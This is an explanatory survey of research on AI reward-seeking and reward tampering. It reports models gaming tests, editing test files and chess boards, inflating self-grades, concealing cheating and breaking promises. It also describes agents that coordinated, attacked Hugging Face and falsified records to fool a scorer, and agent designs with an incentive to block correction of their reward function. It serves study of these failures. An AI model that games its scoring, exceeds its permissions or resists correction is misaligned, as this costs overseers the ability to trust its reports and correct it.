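If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the rival would have a negative gap.

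When averaging across tasks, the researchers compared the logarithms of the odds, *R*/(1 − *R*), instead of the percentages. This keeps the measure useful when a feature is already very common or very rare. A rise from 50 to 59 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies them by 11.

### What happened as training went on

OpenAI supplied four snapshots, or checkpoints, of o3 from a training run aimed only at improving its capabilities, without safety training. The researchers tested three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies to cover every feature and pair of parties in both directions.

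Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the result, because if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority, the other gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short Python problems, but small and sometimes uncertain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

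The researchers also tested honesty, since quotation marks are harmless. The model had to complete a coding task using a restricted tool, but could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
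|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might conclude that the model was fairly honest.

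### Checking the measurement

A large gap is informative only if the method can tell reward-seekers from other models. To check this, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the new version had moved towards the user. That explanation is plausible, but the check was only partly successful.

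Redwood Research ran a more independent check on two models that it had trained to reward hack, and both had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average gap on one style feature rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that the gpt-oss-120b version took to reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so that version, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

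### How far the result goes

The o3 checkpoints came from one training run and lacked the safety training that OpenAI's released o3 had. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which used similar number puzzles, found that the released o3 followed hints about reward less often than the late checkpoint. But safety training may not remove the tendency, since the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released to the public, already had the 33-point gap.

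Højmark and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They had to adjust the training recipe and documents extensively to get reliable results, so if another model showed no gap, it might only mean that the model had not absorbed the documents. Most of the tasks were short. The documents about one party may also have been more believable than those about another, since a grader that checks coding style is more plausible than company leaders who care about quotation marks. This could exaggerate the gap at any one checkpoint, but it is less likely to explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint received the same documents.

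The study also measures only behaviour, not what happens inside the model. The companion post summarises some evidence Anthropic has about the internals of its Claude models. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Anthropic described the changes as mostly superficial ones in style and presentation.

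OpenAI had earlier found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of some capabilities training, including in games. But more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily increase every worrying tendency. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tracked behaviours such as self-preservation, acquiring resources and resisting oversight in the language model OLMo-3. The rate of these behaviours was 25.0 per cent before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1 per cent near step 200, and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end of training. They differ from reward-seeking, so the result doesn't contradict the o3 trend, but it does show that extrapolating from a few early checkpoints can be misleading.

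None of this refutes Turner's prediction. He says he would be wrong if ordinary training produced a system that, across varied tasks, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise did so to finish the task, and did not try to influence the reward signal. Turner also points out that when Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model almost never did so.

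A reply to Turner's later post suggests that models like o3 "want" to "solve the task", at least when coding, and that what they count as the task is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended. This description fits both sets of evidence. Such a model might interfere with the tests that check its code but have no interest in the number those tests produce. The reply's author expects that if this tendency keeps growing, it will make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure desire for reward would.

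### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might pursue reward as a *final goal*, for its own sake, or as an *instrumental goal*, because reward leads to something else it wants. For example, it might please the grader so that developers don't retrain it, then pursue its real aim once nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate the two. Both produce a grader gap, because either way the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

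The difference matters because the two kinds of model would behave differently when pleasing the grader no longer helped. An instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to keep behaving well. A final reward-seeker's behavior without a grader is harder to predict. Redwood Research suggests that it might act as if it were still in training. It also suggests that developers would probably notice something wrong with such a model before it became dangerous, because the model has little reason to pass up reward now for later opportunities.

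A model's written reasoning doesn't settle which kind it is. As Turner notes, a model that writes about getting higher reward might want reward, want something that reward brings, be imitating stories about AI, or be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

The odd-and-even puzzles led to a dispute over whether training with rewards produces agents that want reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the late o3 checkpoint often followed the hint about reward instead of the instructions. It sometimes did so even when told that this would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. It ignored the hint when the number was labelled a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just reacting to a conspicuous clue.

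One commenter argued that only a model close to a final reward-seeker would behave like this, because a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself for such a small prize. One of the post's authors disagreed, noting that the model often convinced itself that it wouldn't be caught or that the threat of review was a bluff. A schemer might also reason, correctly, that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over such a minor offence. The author concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

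In October 2026 Apollo Research published a paper on another language model, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. A model that seeks reward to protect its goals from training has to reason this way, but the reasoning alone doesn't show that it has such goals.

Redwood proposes "honest tests" to tell whether a model wants reward for its own sake or wants future influence. Developers would give the model real control over its own training in a sealed-off setting and tell it truthfully what they were doing. A model that wanted reward for its own sake should set its reward to the maximum, even if this meant that developers would never deploy it, while one that wanted future influence should not. The test works only if the model believes the developers, and the late o3 checkpoint regularly suspected a trick. Redwood also warns that training a model to pass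 these tests may only teach it to stop believing that they are honest.

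## Have AI systems tampered with their own scoring?

Language models have repeatedly interfered with the programs that score them, mostly in tests of their abilities. A test score normally doesn't change the model, so a model that falsifies one is tampering with a stand-in for reward. In a few experiments, researchers have also let models influence the reward used to train them.

Much of what evaluators call cheating exploits a weak test without tampering with the scoring. A coding model does this when it writes down the expected answers instead of solving the problem, much as the boat exploited its points. Editing the test file is tampering, because it changes the scoring itself. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which agents can easily do either, and checks separately for edited test files. Published cheating rates often combine both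 behaviors.

### Models that influence their own training

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models that learn minor gaming go on to tamper with their reward. They trained models on a sequence of tasks that could be gamed, starting with mild cases such as flattering the user, and then gave them access to the code that calculated their reward. In rare cases the models rewrote the code, although nobody had trained them to do so. This is reward-function tampering in the strict sense, but the researchers had deliberately made it possible.

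Africa and Ting made tampering far easier by letting models set their own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model went through 500 rounds of training under each of three arrangements:

- In the control arrangement, the model answered and received its true score as reward.
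- In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the true score.
- In the self-grading arrangement, the grade was the reward.

The prompts for the last two were identical, so any difference between them must come from the grade's control over reward.

A reward maximiser would always give itself full marks if a perfect grade were always available and nobody punished a false one later. Suppose a perfect grade earns 1 and honest work earns at most *r* per step on average, where *r* is below 1. Let *V* be the largest total reward available from the next step onwards, and γ the discount on future reward. A false perfect grade now, followed by whatever behaviour earns the most reward, is worth 1 + γ*V*. Honest work now is worth at most *r* + γ*V*. The false grade is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent cares about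 the future.

The trained models behaved much as the calculation predicts. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control arrangement, its accuracy reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation was about 0.92 for self-graded summaries, but it was already about 0.55 in the honest arrangement, where a high grade earned no reward, so more than half of it was ordinary overconfidence.

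Grade inflation was smaller when the right answer was clear. With self-grading, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20. In the honest arrangement, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic. Cheating also didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

This is the simplest kind of input tampering, since the reward function copies a grade and the model supplies a false one. But the experiment is little evidence about whether a model would look for such an opportunity. The training method makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before a high reward, including the high grade itself. A model could therefore learn to give itself full marks without representing that its grade determines its reward. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens behaviour, and it means a model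 can tamper without being a reward maximiser.

Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive that Africa and Ting had created. They warn that this separation may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades because developers use them to decide whether to deploy it. Their experiment couldn't detect this, and it tested only two small models on three simple tasks, which is a narrow basis for predictions about larger models.

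Training that rewards cheating may also affect behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in training environments similar to its production ones went on to misbehave more widely. Reward hacking can involve either gaming or tampering. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic research from August 2026 with a similar result.

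How far reward hacking spreads seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Even with these exploits available, the researchers found it harder than expected to get models to reward hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that their Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over between coding problems. When they instead trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalised it much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

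### Chess against an engine

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine, to see what they would do when they couldn't win honestly. Models trained to reason at length before acting, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, often hacked the game without any hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

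Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly. It did so by editing the file that stored the board. This counts as input tampering because the model gave the game a position that neither side had reached by playing. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a milder act. In November, Hoang repeated an earlier chess experiment with OpenAI's Astra model. The prompt said that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

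Using the engine did not interfere with the scoring process. The wins happened on the board and the program recorded them correctly, so this is gaming at most. Hoang doubted that it was even gaming, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably treat the tools on its computer as part of its ability.

To find out, Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid engines, but Astra used none in five games and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, and a model that used the engine in 45 per cent of games would still avoid it in all five about once in twenty tries. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is much too large to be due to chance.

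Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings three times each and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Three short definitions that mentioned reasoning reduced it to none, while "Your own knowledge" left it at three games in ten.

The "own reasoning" prompt still told Astra that only a win would score, and Astra lost nine of the ten games it played with that prompt. It gave up the score to do the task as described, which is the opposite of what Turner's reward optimizer would do. Astra might have suspected that using the engine would disqualify it, but the prompt contained no such rule. Astra's failure to mention the engine in the original games is harder to explain as an innocent misreading, although a model that thought the engine was allowed might have seen no need to report it.

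In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long pointed out that an experimenter can try every wording and see which one works, but someone using AI for a practical purpose has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. This is a good objection to treating the problem as solved, but it doesn't support the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule, and the original 20 games are weak evidence for that claim.

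### Cheating in capability tests

In other cases, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. METR found that the models could tell that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. The exploits that changed how the scoring code ran were reward tampering in the strict sense.

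A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, then tried to conceal what it had done. Taking a hidden solution leaves the scorer working normally, so METR's rate also includes cheating that isn't tampering.

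Rates of reward hacking vary greatly with the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with functions used in the evaluation. The rate at which models took these shortcuts ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

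In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The models had to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. They were supposed to hack, but only within set limits, and no one prompted them to cheat. A separate language model then read each run and marked any attempt to cheat.

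All five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. Most of this is not tampering, because a model that finds the answer online or steals it from the evaluation software has not changed how its work is scored.

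In one case, an error in AISI's setup made a task impossible. The model tried so persistently to get around this that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and more than half the time they did not describe it as wrong. Some may have thought the action was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, but in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A misunderstanding like the one Hoang suspected can't explain those runs.

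AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It attributes the differences in cheating between models to how developers trained each one. It treats its rates as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest known attempt by AI agents to defeat their own scoring took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular software vulnerability and capture a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some were assigned vulnerabilities that could not be exploited, and many of these agents began looking for a way to cheat.

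METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main motive appeared to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers.

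Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained improperly, so they looked for a general way to make a false success look genuine. Some tried to replace the software they were meant to attack, some tried to alter the record, and others tried to interfere with the grading.

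These were attempts at actual tampering. Falsifying a record to mislead the scorer is input tampering, and changing the grading process is reward-function tampering. About 7 per cent of the runs that METR examined contained successful falsifications of the record, all on a small scale. Breaking into Hugging Face was a way to gather information about the scorer and did not itself change any score.

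As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, so submitting the flags they already had would have worked. The agents acted on their beliefs about the grader even where those beliefs were false, which is hard to explain as a simple habit of taking any available shortcut. This behaviour fits the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues used when they measured the grader gap in o3.

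It is less clear that each agent was pursuing its own score. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the others, which would be a strange choice for an agent that cared only about reward on its own run. However, some of these agents thought they had already seen a flag improperly and would be disqualified anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

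The investigation had limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says the account notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

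The most important open question is whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it. The Decoder lists this question in its coverage of METR's call for fuller investigations. The incident shows that trained agents will work hard to deceive a scorer, but it remains unclear which part of their training made them do so.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

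In December 2026, press reports said that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than rival agents. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. The tracker's reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

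| Model | Runs with cheating | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

Cheating rates differ greatly between developers, and some model families seem to be improving. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the test can't establish a ranking among the best models. Low rates were also seen earlier, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

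These rates also include behavior other than tampering. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is reckless and may satisfy a crude measure of success, but it doesn't interfere with the measurement. A model could therefore have a high rate on this test without ever tampering with a scorer.

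The results also can't be compared with METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol to show that OpenAI's models went from the worst to the best within months, because METR used long software tasks and a different definition of cheating. Hoang's Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games under the original wording, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent in Gray Swan's testing. The two Astra models may differ, but so do the tests, and rewording a single ambiguous phrase reduced the number of chess games in which Hoang's Astra used an engine to almost none.

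A more basic difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of the runs it takes to be real work and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of 1 per cent. A newer model could therefore have a lower measured rate either because it cheats less or because it recognises more tests. The promise test on o3 also showed that a low rate can be misleading.

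Evaluators can reduce this problem but can't yet eliminate it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them, but a model that hasn't memorised a scenario may still notice that it looks artificial. Anthropic found signs of such awareness in some of its simulated deployments. It drew its main examples from runs in which the model never said that it was in a test, but conceded that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

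The low rates are still some evidence even if models recognise that they are being tested. Recognition would have to vary enormously between models to explain the whole gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent, and nobody has shown that it does. The agents in the July incident also knew that they were in an evaluation, and this gave them a scorer to defeat instead of restraining them. A model's behaviour probably depends on whether it thinks the test is meant to detect cheating or measure results. A fall in the rate on tests meant to detect cheating is therefore weak evidence about tests that measure results, and even weaker evidence about ordinary work.

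Reports from ordinary work show that the behaviour occurs outside tests, but not how often. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users have described in public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories and labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the individual reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident. The reports also come from people who noticed that something was wrong, so they are less likely to include cases where a model tampered with its tests successfully.

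## Can an agent be built so that it leaves its reward function alone?

Developers can try to isolate or encrypt the process that produces an agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper, so that greater capability would not make tampering more likely. They check each design by drawing a diagram of what the agent can affect and what affects its reward.

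### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes represent the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes represent utilities, which are the quantities it tries to maximize, and round nodes represent everything else that matters. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

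Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a program that chooses which posts to show someone and earns utility from clicks. In their causal diagram, an arrow runs from the choice of posts to the clicks. Another path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks, because posts can change people's opinions, which affect what they click on. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but no arrow runs from the posts to those opinions, because the posts come later.

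An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility, meaning that the agent can affect the variable and the variable can affect the utility. The user's later opinions meet both conditions, so the program may have a reason to manipulate them, for instance because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The program would also gain from controlling the original opinions, but it can't change them.

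The formal definition separates the effect of one variable from everything else the decision does. Let *U* be the agent's utility, *X* a variable and *d* some decision the agent could make. *U*(*X* as under *d*) is the utility the agent would get if *X* took the value that *d* would give it, while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on *X* if, for every optimal policy,

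E[*U*(*X* as under *d*)] ≠ E[*U*],

where E means the average over everything uncertain. If no path runs from the decision through *X* to the utility, the two sides are always equal.

The diagram also suggests that the designers could fix this by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions then no longer affect the utility, but the program still has an incentive to find posts the user would like. The predictions must reflect the user's original preferences, because a model trained on people whose opinions the feed had already changed would bring the problem back.

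A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* depend on another. For example, some users' opinions might never change, whatever they read. If a path exists, at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram produces the incentive, but the real numbers may not.

The absence of a path in the diagram is only partly reassuring, because the redesigned program could still polarise its users as a side effect of showing them what they like. The method also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it depends on the diagram being right. If the designers leave out an arrow for a real influence, they may wrongly conclude that the agent lacks an incentive.

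### Rocks and diamonds

In the grid where floor tiles set how much each diamond and rock is worth, the designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values start out reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks. It can correct both values by crossing the user's tile, or flip either one by stepping on the tile that sets it.

Suppose the agent changes the reward parameters so that diamonds and rocks both count as +1, and then delivers one diamond and two rocks. It observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 at every step, but the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

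| What the agent does | Diamond and rock parameters | Delivers | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Crosses the user's tile | +1, −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flips the diamond parameter | +1, +1 | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary reward maximiser chooses the last row, and does worse by the designers' standard than if it had delivered nothing. In the diagram, two paths lead from the agent's action to the reward, one through the positions of the rocks and diamonds and the other through the parameters. The designers want the agent to use only the first path, so they need a way to cut the second.

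### Judging the future by the present reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It can replace its utility function if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

Everitt and colleagues call the general principle *current-reward-function optimisation*. An ordinary agent at step *k* tries to maximise

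*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + *R*(*S*ₘ; Θₘ),

where *S* is the state at each step, Θ is the reward function in force at that step, and *m* is the last step. The redesigned agent maximises

*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + *R*(*S*ₘ; Θₖ).

The only change is that the present reward function, Θₖ, scores every future state. The agent can't alter Θₖ, because Θₖ was in place before the agent acted.

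In the grid, the redesigned agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If it considers flipping the diamond parameter and delivering everything, it scores the result with the unflipped parameters, which gives −1 + 2 = 1 per step. Delivering only the two rocks scores 2 per step, so it has no reason to flip the parameter.

This protects the function but not its inputs. A Gödel machine's utility function is usually the total reward it expects to receive as input. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the best plan might be to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, in which case the machine might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

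### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

To leave its reward function alone, an agent that judges the future by its present function must also correctly predict what it will do after a change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show why in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. The paper compares three ways the agent might evaluate this command.

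| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Who does it expect to choose its later actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Itself, before or after the change | Replaces the function |
| Ignorant | The present one | Itself as it is now | Doesn't care either way |
| Realistic | The present one | Itself as it will be after the change | Keeps playing chess |

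The hedonistic agent chooses plans by how highly each future moment will score under the standard it holds at that moment. If it changes its standard so that every step scores 1, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. No plan, including playing chess, can reach a higher total. At worst, the agent then acts only to survive and keep receiving its new score.

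The ignorant agent scores the future correctly but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now. It therefore expects that changing its utility function or damaging its own circuits would make no difference. It has no incentive to enter the command that changes its utility function, but it might do so by accident.

The realistic agent foresees that a version of itself that gave every outcome a score of 1 would have no reason to play well. That version would win less often, which is worse by the agent's present standard, so the agent leaves the function alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of this result by induction. Suppose the agent hands control to a successor that would act worse in some situation that might arise. The successor does worse there, and no better anywhere else, when judged by the present utility function. Its average score is therefore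 lower, and an optimal agent will not choose it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's own choices and to those of every later successor.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown a weaker result. Its agent modifies itself only if it expects a definite gain, and so never changes its utility function. The 2016 theorem doesn't require a definite gain. A realistic agent may break ties in any way, and any change it makes is still harmless as judged by its original utility function.

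The theorem assumes the agent can make any change to itself at any time, so it should also cover less powerful agents. But it also assumes the agent knows what each change would do. A person could damage their brain by accident because they didn't know an action would harm it, and a realistic agent that is still learning could make the same mistake.

### Resisting correction and accepting it

In practice, people may need to change the reward function while the agent is working. An agent that always uses its current function will then change its plans. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistent* behaviour. An agent can handle it in two ways.

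A *TI-considering* agent, which is the same as the realistic agent, takes into account the effect of later changes to its reward function. In the grid, it foresees that crossing the user's tile would lead it to deliver the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1. It therefore walks around the user, avoids the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. Avoiding the user counts as tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, so this agent no longer has an incentive to rewrite its reward function, but it does have one to stop people from changing it.

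The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had predicted such behaviour in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted, so it has good reason to prevent the change beforehand. In the diagram, this reason is a path from the agent's first action to its later reward function, then to its later action, and then to a state that the first reward function scores.

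A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep its present reward function forever. In the grid, the user stands in its way. A detour would take extra steps and, under that assumption, gain nothing, so the agent crosses the user's tile. Its reward function changes, and at the next step it makes a new plan with the corrected function and goes for the diamond. Its diagram has no path through the later reward function because its plan doesn't depend on that function.

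This agent reasons much like the ignorant chess player. Its indifference looked like a defect in 2016 because it left the agent liable to damage itself, but the same indifference lets a person correct the agent. Which design is better depends on whether accidental changes or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger. Uncorrected mistakes seem more serious when people are unsure that they have written the right reward function, as they nearly always are.

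But indifference doesn't make an agent seek correction. If the user had been standing out of the way, the TI-ignoring agent would have had no reason to visit them and would have kept gathering rocks. If a parameter tile had been on its shortest route, it would have had no reason to avoid the tile. It also can't prepare for a correction it knows is coming, and may carry rocks to the goal until the user tells it to stop.

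*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a more recent method, gives the agent a reason to accept updates to its goal. Every action comes in two versions, one that rejects updates and one that accepts them. The method first works out how valuable each action would be if the agent could reject updates without penalty. It then uses that value as the reward for both versions and adds a small bonus to the one that accepts.

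Suppose going straight to work would be worth 10 if the agent could freely reject updates, and first disabling the update system would be worth 9 because it takes time. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to work and accepting updates scores 10.1, the highest of the four options. Disabling the system gains nothing, because actions are already scored as if the agent will keep its goal. As with TI-ignoring agents, this method has the agent evaluate its actions by a future that may not happen.

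*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a related approach in which a safety layer partly or fully suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate updates to its utility function. If the suppression is only partial, a capable agent might act on the remaining incentive.

Some ordinary learning algorithms may already behave in one of these ways. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action afterwards, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. If people sometimes interrupt a robot and make it turn back, Sarsa counts the lost reward and can learn to avoid being interrupted, while Q-learning does not count it.

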